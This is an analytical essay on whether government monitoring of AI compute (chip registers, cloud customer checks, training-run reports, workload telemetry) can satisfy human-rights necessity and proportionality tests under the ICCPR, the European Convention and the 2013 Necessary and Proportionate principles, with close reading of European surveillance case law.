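# Necessity and Proportionality Standards for Justifying Compute Surveillance

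## What compute monitoring is and what the human-rights test asks

Compute monitoring is any duty or technique that lets a government, or a body acting for it, learn who holds the processing power ("compute") behind advanced AI, where it is, or what its users do with it. Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres and either use themselves or rent out as a cloud service. Developers measure a training run, the long computation that produces a model, by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. Some governments have already tied reporting duties to such totals, and researchers have proposed measures well beyond reporting.

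Human-rights law judges state surveillance by what lawyers usually call the test of necessity and proportionality, which courts and United Nations bodies developed for telephone taps, stored phone records and police cameras. A state that limits someone's privacy must base the measure on a clear law, pursue a legitimate aim, show that the measure is needed for that aim, and keep the harm to privacy in proportion to the benefit. Compute monitoring is hard to judge by this test because the harm its supporters want to prevent could be catastrophic, and experts disagree about how likely it is. The open question is which evidence of danger would justify which measure, for how long and under whose review.

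### Why regulators look at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for monitoring compute. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is physical. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and nobody can take it back. Chips have finite capacity, their owners can refuse access to them, and inspectors can count them.

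Frontier training also leaves traces because it typically takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, housed in buildings that need large power connections and are mostly visible in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres of the largest class in 2023. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

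Sastry and colleagues argue that waiting to police the finished product, as regulators do in most industries, would miss the worst cases. Running a copy of a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so copies are hard to find, and thieves or foreign states may hold some of them. Ansari (2026) makes the same argument in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and adds that chip-making may no longer be so concentrated by the time meters built into the chips are widespread. The meters would need 18 months to four years of development and about four more years to spread.

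Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, though, that compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Every year, better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given ability. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's openly published models with $200 and a single chip. Monitoring large training runs would not have detected either project.

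A newer argument for oversight comes from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories believe that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. They do not ask for a slowdown now, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*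 reports that they disagree with each other.

The statement never mentions compute monitoring. Linking the two is a fairly natural inference, because companies or countries that agree to slow down will want proof that the others have done so, and chips are easier to check than intentions. The statement is evidence that many well-informed people want an option prepared, but it falls well short of showing that any particular measure is necessary today.

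Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance can "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Because people use computers for so much of their lives, any monitoring of computing may expose private information. Reports from cloud providers could reveal sensitive facts about their customers, and a government record of who trains which AI models would attract spies.

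They propose five guardrails: leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, using privacy-preserving techniques, reserving controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, reviewing thresholds at least yearly, and adding legal safeguards. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so the narrow scope is realistic. Much of this overlaps with the human-rights test, but a legislature can choose whether to adopt a guardrail, whereas the test bars a state from using a measure it cannot show is needed.

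### The measures, from least to most revealing

The order below is rough because a customer check identifies people, while a report on a training run need not, but the report reveals more about the work.

1. A chip sales register is a ledger in which manufacturers and resellers record each transfer of AI chips. It shows who owns how many, and auditors can use it to trace chips that smugglers have diverted.
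2. Location verification confirms where a chip physically is, for instance by timing its replies to servers at known positions. It yields a place and nothing about the chip's work, and members of the US Congress have proposed making it compulsory for exported chips.
3. Data-centre reporting obliges the owner of a large computing cluster to tell the government that it exists, where it is and how powerful it is. Executive Order 14110 imposed such a duty in the United States from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025.
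4. A know-your-customer check (KYC) obliges a cloud provider to verify who is renting large amounts of compute and to keep or report the record. Ansari's version covers the customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose, so the file is partly about named individuals.
5. Developer reports of large training runs tell a regulator that a company is planning or has finished a run above a training-compute threshold, a number of FLOP fixed in law. The regulator may also require the results of safety tests.
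6. Workload telemetry consists of technical measurements of a computing job, such as its duration, chip count, power draw and network traffic. An observer can infer from them what kind of job it is without reading the program.
7. Inspection of code, data or prompts means that an official, or software acting for one, reads what the customer runs, what the model learns from or what its users type. It reaches content directly, and it can expose people who have no part in building AI.

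Cloud companies already hold much of the data that compute monitoring would use. Ansari notes that they log chip-hours, chip types, power and bandwidth for billing and fraud detection. A monitoring law would often require them to give the state data they already collect, or forbid them to delete it.

### Where the test comes from and whom it binds

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. The Covenant had 167 states parties by mid-2014, according to *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its articles are not self-executing, so a person cannot normally sue under them in an American court. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

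Article 17 contains no list of permitted exceptions, so whether an interference is allowed depends on the meaning of "unlawful" and "arbitrary". The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that supervises the Covenant, explained both words in *General Comment 16* (1988). "Unlawful" covers any interference without a basis in law. "Arbitrary", from which the rest of the test developed, can cover interference that national law allows, if it is unreasonable in the circumstances.

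Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is more explicit. It requires any interference with private life or correspondence to be in accordance with the law and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, including national security and public safety. The Convention binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom and every EU country, but does not bind the United States. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has produced the most detailed case law on surveillance, and Murray, in *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI*, considers the court's conclusions broadly relevant to the Covenant as well.

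The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must be set out in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary and proportionate, and serve an objective of general interest. The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, and member states "only when they are implementing Union law" (FRA, *EU Charter of Fundamental Rights*). It would therefore apply to a reporting duty under the EU's AI Act, but might not apply to a scheme that a member state runs wholly on its own authority.

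No court appears to have applied any of these texts to compute monitoring yet. Applying them to chips and training runs therefore requires an argument by analogy, which a judge could reject.

### The test in order

A court first decides whether there is an interference, which is easy to show for communications. In a 2014 report, OHCHR rejected the idea that data about a communication matter less than its content, and counted collection and storage as an interference even if nobody consults the records. The state must then justify the interference. OHCHR's later report of the same title, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2018), extended this duty to states that regulate a company holding a person's information, such as a cloud provider. It is harder to decide whether a count of chip-hours reveals enough about any person to be an interference.

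Next, monitoring must be authorized by a law that people can find and use to work out who may collect what, and when. The UN Human Rights Committee wants the law to specify the "precise circumstances" in which monitoring is allowed, and the designated authority to decide case by case. Case-by-case decisions fit a wiretap better than a standing duty to file reports.

States rarely have trouble naming a legitimate aim, since national security and public safety both qualify. Murray argues that the aim must be specific to be useful. For police use of live facial recognition, he finds "preventing crime" too broad because it describes everything the police do, but he considers stopping suspected members of banned terrorist groups at a border post specific enough. "Preventing AI catastrophe" is also too broad. "Finding out before release whether a developer has tested its model for help with biological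 weapons" is specific enough for someone to measure success.

The measure must also work, and the sources set different standards for this. The Internet Society (2014), summarising that year's UN report, gives the minimum as "some chance of" achieving the objective. Privacy International's *Legality, Necessity and Proportionality* is stricter. It says the technology must be necessary to a defined goal rather than "a mere advantage", and independent evidence should support the expected benefit. The Strasbourg court looks for a "pressing social need" and for relevant and sufficient reasons. When hardly any government has tried a measure, the choice of standard may decide whether it passes.

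An effective measure can still fail the human-rights test if a less intrusive one would work about as well. In 2018, OHCHR required "the least intrusive option available". Murray offers a more practical version, in which officials ask what existing methods already achieve and what the new one adds. He also distinguishes a tool that continues an existing power from one that amounts to a step-change. He argues that savings in money and staff may help justify a continuation, but not a step-change. A government that replaced an annual form with a live feed from every large data centre would be making a step-change, so by Murray's reasoning it could not justify the feed by needing fewer inspectors.

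The court then weighs the gravity and likelihood of the harm, and how much the measure helps prevent it, against what the state learns, how many people it learns about, and whether they will hold back from lawful speech or research as a result. No benefit justifies a measure that destroys the essence of the right.

Safeguards come last in this order, though courts often treat them as part of the balancing test or of the law's quality. They determine who authorises the measure, who sees the data, when officials must delete it and where a person can complain.

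### One measure run through the test

A statute might require any developer planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP to give a regulator its name, the site, the planned total compute and, later, the results of its safety tests.

The report concerns a company and its machines, so it interferes with rights only slightly, and perhaps not at all. The interference grows if the form requires researchers' names or the contents of the training data, so a careful legislature would assume an interference and apply the rest of the test. The law can be very clear, because a developer knows in advance how many FLOP it plans to use. But the law is no longer clear if the regulator can add fields to the form at will.

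A state can use the reporting duty to learn what compliant frontier developers are about to build, but the duty is close to useless for finding a secret project, because the secret developer will not file a report. Ansari observes that the American, European and British arrangements have all relied on figures that developers supply themselves, with no independent technical check. The duty would also not cover a small specialised model trained on biological data.

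One milder option is for outsiders to estimate a company's compute from public information, but Sastry and colleagues judge such estimates too coarse on their own. Another is to test models by agreement with developers, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, which works only as long as the developers agree. A legal duty would be more reliable, which matters if companies have begun to withhold information but adds little if they publish it anyway.

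The balance looks favourable. Sastry and colleagues put the rental price of 10^26 operations at no less than $100 million in 2024, far more than any individual or university laboratory could afford. The main risk is a leak, which would hurt the developer and could help a rival state. The statute would therefore need secure storage, a short list of permitted readers, a ban on other uses, a right of appeal and a date for review. With these safeguards and its modest aim, the duty probably passes even without much proof of catastrophe. Telemetry and inspection reveal far more, so the same thin evidence of danger would not justify them.

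### Which evidence answers which question

The steps require different kinds of evidence. Rights texts, including a set of principles that civil-society groups published in 2013, help settle whether compute records are protected. Court judgments show which safeguards judges insist on and whether companies and foreign customers can claim the right. Evidence on the legal basis comes from executive orders, statutes and bills. The legislative record also shows what happened to surveillance powers with expiry dates.

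The closest evidence on whether compute monitoring works comes from other kinds of monitoring. It includes official reviews of bulk surveillance, the collection of data about many people without prior suspicion of each, and research on the reports that banks file on their customers. Technical studies help assess whether a less intrusive measure would give the state as much information, and measurements of actual training runs show whom a threshold covers. The history of oversight bodies indicates whether safeguards hold up in practice. Weighing the benefits of monitoring against its intrusion on rights requires evidence about how severe a catastrophe might be, how likely it is, and whether monitoring compute would reveal the danger in time.

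## The 2013 principles and whether compute records are protected information

The *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013), published by a coalition of campaigners called Necessary and Proportionate, is the most detailed attempt to turn the human-rights test into rules for surveillance. More than 40 privacy and security experts began the work in Brussels in October 2012 and continued it in Rio de Janeiro that December. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, shared the core drafting with a Canadian law clinic, an Indian research centre, Privacy International and Access. They finished on 10 July 2013, weeks after Edward Snowden began leaking documents about American and British surveillance. More than 400 organisations have signed the principles.

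### How much authority the principles have

The principles are not law. No state has ratified them, and an organisation's signature does not bind any government. The coalition maintains that they only explain what existing treaties require. EFF said the 2014 revision added the word "clarify" to make this plain.

The coalition's legal commentary is more modest. Necessary and Proportionate's *Global Legal Analysis*, written by EFF and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, concedes that international bodies have not formally endorsed every approach it suggests. A companion analysis for the Americas (Necessary and Proportionate, 2016) described some of the principles as an attempt to "fill the void" in international law.

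The commentary also shows where the principles went further than the Strasbourg court had by 2014. They require a judge to approve surveillance beforehand, which the court considered desirable but did not always require. They call for the state to notify the people it has watched, which the court had not made a general condition. They also protect data about a communication as strongly as its content, while the court protected it less.

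Official bodies have taken some notice of the principles. OHCHR's 2014 report cited them in a footnote, among the "views of independent experts" that help explain what "arbitrary or unlawful" means in Article 17. EFF cites that report and one by a US presidential review group as signs of the principles' influence. EFF's *Summary of the 13 Necessary and Proportionate Principles* (2019) calls them "an established benchmark", but EFF helped draft them. Frank La Rue, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, defined communications surveillance in similar terms in April 2013 (La Rue (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*). He had attended an EFF workshop on the subject four months earlier, so his agreement is not fully independent.

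The principles are therefore good evidence of what advocates and some UN experts believe human-rights law requires, but much weaker evidence of what a court will enforce. A government could probably breach several of them without losing a case.

### The thirteen principles and the 2014 revision

The principles do four jobs:

- Five of them decide whether the state may use surveillance at all: legality, legitimate aim, necessity, adequacy (the measure must suit its aim) and proportionality.
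- Three protect the person under surveillance. An independent judge decides, the procedure follows published law, and the state notifies the person in time for a challenge.
- Two let the public check the system, through published figures on surveillance requests and an independent overseer with access to secret material.
- Three close off ways round the others. They forbid compulsory monitoring features in products, stop states from using foreign governments to evade their own laws, and call for penalties and remedies when surveillance is illegal.

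The coalition calls the final version, Necessary and Proportionate's *The Principles* (2014), authoritative and describes its changes as mostly superficial, but some of them matter a good deal for compute monitoring.

The 2013 text contained two proportionality tests. In a criminal investigation, the state had to show a judge a high degree of probability that someone had committed or would commit a serious crime. A lighter test, which required no proof that any harm was probable, applied where the purpose put nobody at risk of prosecution, investigation, discrimination or another violation of their rights. Under it, the state had to satisfy an independent authority, which need not be a court, that it had considered less invasive methods, would take only relevant information and would use it only for the approved purpose.

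The final version has a single test, which includes the probability standard and extends it from crimes to other "specific" threats. EFF explained that readers had been confused about the role of the two tests, and hoped that the change was "not very substantive in the end". But the change matters a great deal for a regulator that wants routine reports from an industry.

The revision also removed an instruction to weigh "the benefit sought to be achieved" against the harm to rights. The final text doesn't name the benefit, but it still requires officials to consider how sensitive the information is, how severe the infringement is and other competing interests. The older wording suits supporters of compute monitoring better because their case rests on the size of the danger monitoring might avert.

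### What counts as protected information

The principles govern only "communications surveillance", which means "monitoring, intercepting, collecting, obtaining, analysing, using, preserving, retaining, interfering with, accessing or similar actions" directed at information about a person's past, present or future communications. "Protected information" is anything that "includes, reflects, arises from, or is about a person's communications" and is "not readily available and easily accessible to the general public". Communications are "activities, interactions, and transactions transmitted through electronic mediums", and the examples given include the identity of the parties, IP addresses, location-tracking, the time and duration of a communication, and equipment identifiers.

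Older surveillance laws protected the content of a message much more strongly than the data about it (metadata). They followed the model of the post, where anyone handling a letter can read the envelope but must open it to read the letter. In its commentary, Necessary and Proportionate argues that this model no longer works. Someone who intercepts an email gets the content and the metadata together, and agencies now seek more kinds of metadata. Phone metering in the early 1980s recorded the numbers a suspect called and the length of each call, whereas by 2014 agencies also wanted billing data, card details, phone models and locations. La Rue warned that such data become especially revealing when combined. The drafters therefore dropped the old categories and asked what a record can reveal about a person, alone or together with other records.

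The 2013 principles define protected information by its link to communications, but the reason for protecting it is that it can reveal private facts. A compute record might reveal a great deal about someone yet have little to do with anything they communicated, so it could fall outside the definition even though the reason for protection applies.

### Five kinds of compute record

Records of chip sales have the weakest claim to protection. A register entry records that one company sold hardware to another, and a sale of hardware is not a message. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended the definition to cover such an entry on the ground that it "arises from" an electronic order, which is a "transaction", because almost every modern invoice would then be protected too. Location verification is less clear because the definition names location-tracking. A chip's position reveals someone's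 movements if the chip is in a researcher's laptop, but not if it is installed in a data centre.

A facility total, such as the number of chips in a building or the computing it performed in a year, combines the work of many customers and identifies none of them. But if a single laboratory occupies the building and the owner reports every hour, the totals become a detailed record of that laboratory's work. The 2013 principles address this problem by stating that systematic monitoring can reveal so much that otherwise unprotected information needs full protection.

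Customer identity and billing records fit the definition much better. A customer who rents chips remotely sends instructions and receives results over the internet, and the account record may hold names, times and IP addresses. The drafters also refused to put "subscriber information", the details of who owns an account, in a less protected category. The argument against protection is that a cloud company resembles an electricity supplier, whose customers buy a quantity of a product and communicate only with the supplier. That argument is persuasive for a company's name and the size of its bill, but much less so for the customer file that Ansari proposes, which would connect key staff with a stated purpose.

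Workload telemetry is the hardest of the five to classify. A batch training job that a customer submits once and leaves to run for weeks is not obviously a communication between persons, since the chips exchange numbers with one another and a power reading describes a machine at work. La Rue's definition covers information "communicated, relayed or generated over communications networks", which would probably exclude a power reading taken inside the building. The 2013 principles use broader wording that could cover some telemetry, because a job arises from instructions the customer sent electronically, and network traffic logs may contain the IP addresses that the definition names.

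The longer a government keeps telemetry, the stronger the case for protecting it. Suppose a government keeps two years of logs on a small research group and links them to the customer files. It might learn when the group started a new project, which institutions sent it data and which partners it dropped. The 2013 principles were meant to protect such facts about people's associations and research, even where each reading is harmless on its own. Telemetry therefore probably becomes protected information once the state can link it to people and store it.

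Prompts almost certainly qualify as protected information, because a user who types a question to an AI service is sending a message. Only some training data qualify. A collection of private emails plainly includes communications, but published web pages are exempt because anyone can read them, and temperature readings for a weather model aren't about anyone's communications. Unpublished code that a customer sends to a rented machine seems to be the content of a transmission, though a critic could call it a tool rather than a message. An inspector often cannot tell what a dataset holds before opening it, so a cautious state would treat all of this material as protected.

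Necessary and Proportionate calls on the state to settle such questions before it adopts a new technique, and to submit its answer to a court or another democratic overseer. The answer matters most under the principle on the integrity of systems, which allows no balancing. Under it, states should not compel hardware vendors to build in monitoring, compel providers to collect or keep information purely for surveillance, or force users to identify themselves. The document compares such duties to ordering every household to leave its doors unlocked in case the police need to search one.

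If telemetry and customer records are protected, this principle rules out compulsory know-your-customer checks and meters in chips, however serious the danger. It might allow a requirement that cloud companies hand over logs they already keep for billing, but it would not allow a requirement that they stop deleting those logs. OHCHR took a similar view in 2014, when it wrote that requiring telephone and internet companies to retain customers' metadata "appears neither necessary nor proportionate".

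### The probability standard

Under the final text, a state that wants protected information must first establish seven things to a judge:

1. There is a "high degree of probability" that someone has carried out or will carry out a serious crime or a specific threat to a legitimate aim.
2. There is a high degree of probability that the information would supply relevant and material evidence of it.
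3. The state has exhausted less invasive techniques, or they would be futile.
4. Officials will see only what is relevant and material to the alleged crime or threat.
5. They will promptly destroy or return anything else they collect.
6. Only the named authority will have access, for the approved purpose and period.
7. The surveillance will not undermine the essence of privacy or other fundamental freedoms.

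A careful legislature could write the last four into a reporting statute, but the first two are a problem because a routine duty applies to every developer above a training-compute threshold, whether or not anyone suspects it of anything. The regulator asks for reports because it does not know where the danger lies. If 200 reports arrive in a year and one contains evidence of a serious danger, the chance that any given report contains such evidence is 0.5 per cent.

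A general fear of AI catastrophe is also not a "specific threat". The drafters took their strict idea of a legitimate aim from Germany's Constitutional Court, which had ruled that the police may search a computer only where there is "a concrete threat to an important legally-protected interest". The court's examples included danger to life and to the "fundamental prerequisites of human existence". An AI catastrophe would easily be grave enough, but experts cannot show that the threat is concrete when they cannot agree on its probability. The seven conditions do not address whether a small chance of an enormous harm should count for more.

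Necessary and Proportionate would probably reject a suspicionless duty without applying these conditions, which its commentary treats as rules for targeted surveillance. It calls mass surveillance "inevitably disproportionate" because nobody selects the targets. Oddly, this means the state could obtain an order to read a cloud customer's code if it had strong evidence that the customer was designing a pathogen, but could not ask every large developer for a short annual form if the form contained protected information.

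Defenders of reporting can reply that the principles were meant for investigations of people, not the regulation of an industry. The conditions refer to crimes, evidence and allegations, and the commentary draws largely on cases about wiretaps, phone records and police searches. Nobody expects an environmental regulator to show that a crime is probable before it asks a factory for emissions data. The commentary also notes that the compliance and criminal branches of Canada's tax authority face very different legal restrictions, and it objects to sharing data between them.

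The wording only partly supports this reply. The 2013 text expressly covered surveillance for "any other regulatory purpose", and the final text covers any "governmental function", so calling a measure regulation does not take it outside the principles. However, the final text applies the seven conditions only to surveillance for law enforcement, national security or intelligence. A regulator concerned purely with product safety could therefore argue that it must respect the principles but need not prove a probable threat. That argument is hard to sustain for compute monitoring, which governments usually defend on national-security grounds, and EFF's account of the merger suggests that the drafters did not intend this gap.

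The lighter test of 2013 fits industry reporting better, even though the coalition has replaced it. To meet that test, a legislature would have to keep the reports away from police and intelligence agencies and bar anyone from using them against individual researchers. A regulator that found something alarming in a report would need to go to a judge with evidence about that developer before anyone could examine the developer's telemetry or code.

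## What European surveillance judgments would require of compute monitoring

The European Court of Human Rights lets states collect data about people who are not suspected of anything, which the 2013 principles would almost always forbid. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about British mass interception, the digital-rights group Access Now cited the principles to the court, and ARTICLE 19 opposed all collection without suspicion. The court declined to ban such collection, but it ruled against Britain because British law lacked several safeguards. A state that wants compute records from a whole industry is therefore more likely to satisfy the court than the principles, as long as its statute closely controls what officials do with the records.

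### How the court reached its present test

The court first examined secret surveillance in *Klass v. Germany* (1978), after five German lawyers challenged a law that let officials secretly open letters and tap telephones. It ruled for Germany, accepting that a democracy may need secret surveillance. But the judges feared that such surveillance could also destroy democracy, so they required adequate and effective guarantees against abuse. They considered supervision by a judge desirable but not essential.

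In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), the court rejected a complaint about keyword searches of international telephone traffic. It tested German law against six minimum safeguards from earlier wiretap cases. The law had to specify which offences could lead to interception, whom it could affect, how long it could last, how officials would handle the data, what precautions they would take when sharing the data, and when they must erase it. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), which Russia lost, the court confirmed that the same six safeguards apply when the purpose is national security. It also considered who supervised the surveillance, whether people learned of it afterwards, and what remedies they had.

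Two of the six safeguards are designed for cases where the police already have a crime and a suspect. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Grand Chamber, which hears the court's most important cases, decided that these two do not suit bulk interception, because agencies use it to discover threats they don't yet know about. It also found the usual requirement of reasonable suspicion "less germane". Instead, it required "end-to-end safeguards", under which officials must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, an independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards.

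Some lawyers thought the European Court of Human Rights conceded far too much in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. In a separate opinion, one judge called the new safeguards defective, partly because they no longer required suspicion. *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021), a Verfassungsblog post, agreed with critics who saw a "grand normalization of mass surveillance". Dropping the suspicion requirement helps supporters of compute monitoring, since routine reports from every large data centre would also be collected without a suspect.

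The Grand Chamber replaced the six safeguards with eight criteria that domestic law must clearly define. It then applied them to the British regime, under which a minister issued warrants to tap the cables that carry international internet traffic.

| Criterion | The court's finding on Britain |
|---|---|
| 1. Grounds for authorising interception | Broad, but acceptable if other safeguards compensate |
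| 2. Circumstances in which the state may intercept a person's communications | Clear enough |
| 3. Procedure for authorisation | Inadequate |
| 4. Procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Mostly adequate, but ministers described the material that analysts could read too vaguely |
| 5. Precautions when passing material to others | Adequate |
| 6. Limits on duration and storage, and rules for erasure | Adequate, but the government should have published its actual retention periods |
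| 7. Supervision by an independent authority | Independent and effective |
| 8. Independent review afterwards | A robust remedy |

Three failures of authorisation decided the case. No body independent of the government approved the warrants. The warrant applications did not identify the categories of search terms, or "selectors", that analysts would use. Analysts also needed no prior approval for search terms linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address. The court praised the British overseer and the complaints tribunal, but held that they could not make up for these gaps. By the time of the judgment, Britain had already passed new rules in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (Voorhoof, 2021, *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*).

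The European Court of Human Rights also ruled against Britain on a separate scheme, finding that it was not in accordance with the law. This scheme is closer to compute monitoring because it obtained data from service providers instead of tapping cables.

### Monthly telemetry under the eight criteria

Suppose a statute requires every large cloud provider to send a regulator a monthly file listing every job of more than 10^23 operations. For each job, the file gives the customer's account number, the number of chips, the start and finish times, the power draw and the network traffic volume. The regulator's software flags jobs that look like undeclared frontier training, and analysts examine those. The threshold is far below 10^26 because a developer could split a large run into many smaller jobs. At Sastry and colleagues' rental price, 10^23 operations cost more than $100,000, so the file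 would cover some university groups and start-ups as well as the largest companies.

Suppose also that, like most technical proposals, the bill describes which signals to collect and what size of job it covers, but leaves the handling of the data to later rules.

In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages: collection, automated searching, examination by an analyst, and use or sharing. It considered the intrusion slight at first and greatest when an analyst studies a particular person. The telemetry scheme has the same stages, so a court that accepted the comparison would apply fairly light scrutiny to the collection of the monthly file and much stricter scrutiny when an analyst opens one customer's history.

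A compute monitoring statute would first have to state its grounds. British ministers could authorise interception for national security, serious crime, or economic well-being where it affected national security, and the court tolerated this breadth. A compute statute could therefore probably name national security as its ground, although a narrower one, such as "finding training runs above 10^26 FLOP that nobody has reported", would be safer. Bills typically state a purpose without ruling out other uses, and tax, competition and immigration officials might find a list of cloud customers useful. Britain generally barred intercepted material from court proceedings, and a compute statute could bar the information it collects from any proceedings unrelated to AI safety.

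The second criterion should be easier to meet for compute monitoring than for interception. Nobody can predict which cable will carry an email, so the court accepted that Britain could hardly describe in advance whose messages it would collect. A cloud customer, however, can calculate whether a job exceeds 10^23 operations. Jobs below that threshold are harder to deal with, because a provider cannot tell whether 50 small jobs belong to one large run unless it keeps records of small jobs too. If the bill requires providers to detect splitting but sets no further rules, they may log every customer's jobs, and customers could not learn this from reading the law.

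A compute bill is most likely to fail on authorisation, as Britain did. The court requires the authorising body to be independent of the executive, though not necessarily a judge, and to know the purpose of the operation and which channels the state will tap. A government could argue that the legislature authorised the scheme by fixing the reporting duty in the statute. That argument is reasonable for the monthly file, because anyone can read in the law what it must contain. It is much weaker for the software, because the patterns it looks for determine whose work an analyst will see, and someone at the regulator can change them at any time.

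One solution is for an independent tribunal to approve the categories of pattern each year. Before searching for a named customer, an analyst would also have to record the reason and get a second official's approval. A bill that puts the regulator inside a ministry and lets it write its own search rules would repeat the British defect almost exactly.

The court approved of much of how Britain selected and examined material. Analysts could view only material that the searches had indexed, they had to explain in writing why they needed it, and auditors checked their records. The weak point was the minister's certificate, which described what analysts could read in phrases as general as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". A compute statute that let analysts examine "workloads relevant to AI safety" would have the same fault. It should list the features that justify a closer look,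 such as a job's estimated total compute or signs that one customer is using several accounts.

The rules on sharing data abroad could be the hardest to satisfy if governments ever use telemetry to check compliance with an international agreement. Under *Big Brother Watch*, domestic law must set out when the state may transfer material, and the state must ensure that the recipient can store it securely and will restrict further disclosure. An independent body must also oversee transfers. The recipient need not protect privacy as strongly as the sender does, but a European government would still struggle to vouch for a rival power's security services, which are the most likely recipients of data that proves compliance. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), decided the same day, the European Court of Human Rights objected that Swedish law did not require officials to consider individuals'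 privacy before sending intelligence abroad. A bill that merely authorises "cooperation with international partners" would have the same fault.

The sixth requirement is a limit on how long surveillance lasts and how long the material is stored. British national-security warrants lapsed after six months unless the minister renewed them, and a renewal application had to include an assessment of what the interception had achieved so far. The published code set a normal maximum of two years for storage, but the government told the court that it deleted most material within days or months. A monthly reporting duty with no end date has neither limit, so the statute would need an expiry or renewal date for the duty and a separate deletion date for each file.

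In the British case, the court let Britain keep unselected communications data for several months, longer than content, because analysts needed time to piece together small items that looked harmless on their own. A regulator searching for split training runs could make a similar argument for storing data longer. It could not exempt company data from deletion, however. Much compute telemetry contains no personal data, and the Swedish regime failed partly because it had no clear rule on destroying such material.

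The seventh criterion, supervision, requires someone other than the regulator to inspect the regulator's work as it goes on. Britain's commissioner had held high judicial office and could demand any document he needed. In 2016 his office inspected 970 warrants, about 61 per cent of the number in force at the end of the year. The agencies had two months to report back on his recommendations. A compute overseer would need similar powers and staff who can test whether the flagging software works. Technical proposals often rely on the regulator to do the monitoring but do not provide for anyone to supervise the regulator.

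Finally, anyone who suspects that the state has wrongly examined their records must be able to complain to an independent body with the power to stop the practice and order deletion. Britain's tribunal accepted complaints from people who had no proof of surveillance, so the state did not have to notify the people it had monitored. Sweden's arrangements fell short because its inspectorate had a dual role and people who complained received no reasons for the decisions. A compute monitoring bill is likely to let cloud providers appeal against penalties but provide no complaint process for the customers whose records are examined.

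Even if a statute satisfied all eight criteria, the state would still have to prove that the scheme was necessary. The court accepted that bulk interception was vital partly because Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation had studied secret files and found no adequate substitute. Nobody appears to have reviewed workload telemetry in that way.

### Identity checks and the SIM-card case

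The European Court of Human Rights is much more lenient when the state wants to know only who a customer is. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), it voted six to one to uphold a German law that required telephone companies to record the name, address, date of birth and number of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. Two civil-liberties campaigners had complained that the law treated millions of innocent people as potential suspects.

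The judges found the interference "of a rather limited nature" because the records did not show whom a person called, when or from where. This distinguished the case from older ones about phone metering. By the same distinction, a basic know-your-customer file for compute resembles the SIM register, while workload telemetry is more like metering.

*Breyer* also helps a government that has little evidence that its law works. The campaigners argued that no study showed a fall in crime and that criminals could easily use false names or foreign SIM cards. The court answered that registration makes investigations faster and simpler, and that a law can be useful even if some people evade it. It gave Germany extra latitude because European practice varied, with 15 of 34 surveyed states requiring registration. Opponents of KYC for cloud computing object that a determined buyer will use a shell company,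 but under the reasoning in *Breyer*, that objection alone would not defeat a KYC law.

The German system had several safeguards. Companies had to delete the data at the end of the calendar year after the one in which the contract ended. An authority could obtain data only if one legal provision allowed their release and another allowed that authority to request them, an arrangement Germany's Constitutional Court compared to a double door. The system logged every automated retrieval, and anyone could complain to an independent data-protection authority. The European Court of Human Rights did not require a judge's prior approval because it considered review "important, but not decisive" for such a limited data set.

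A cloud law could copy this arrangement almost unchanged: providers would hold the names, and a regulator would request them when it had a specific reason. Ansari's customer file goes further because it includes a stated purpose, whereas the German Constitutional Court stressed that SIM data gave no evidence of what people were doing. Automatically sending every file to the state would also go beyond *Breyer*, because none of the 34 states let its authorities keep their own database of subscribers. If the regulator then linked the identity file to monthly telemetry, the lenient standard would probably no longer apply.

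*Breyer* has had a mixed reception. Vermeulen (2020) remarks that the judges borrowed from EU case law when it suited them, though she thinks the dissenting judge was wrong about the result. De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021) object, in *Adding and removing elements of the proportionality and necessity test*, that the court adjusted the test to reach the outcome it wanted. A state should be cautious about basing a much larger scheme on this one judgment.

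### Retention duties since 2024

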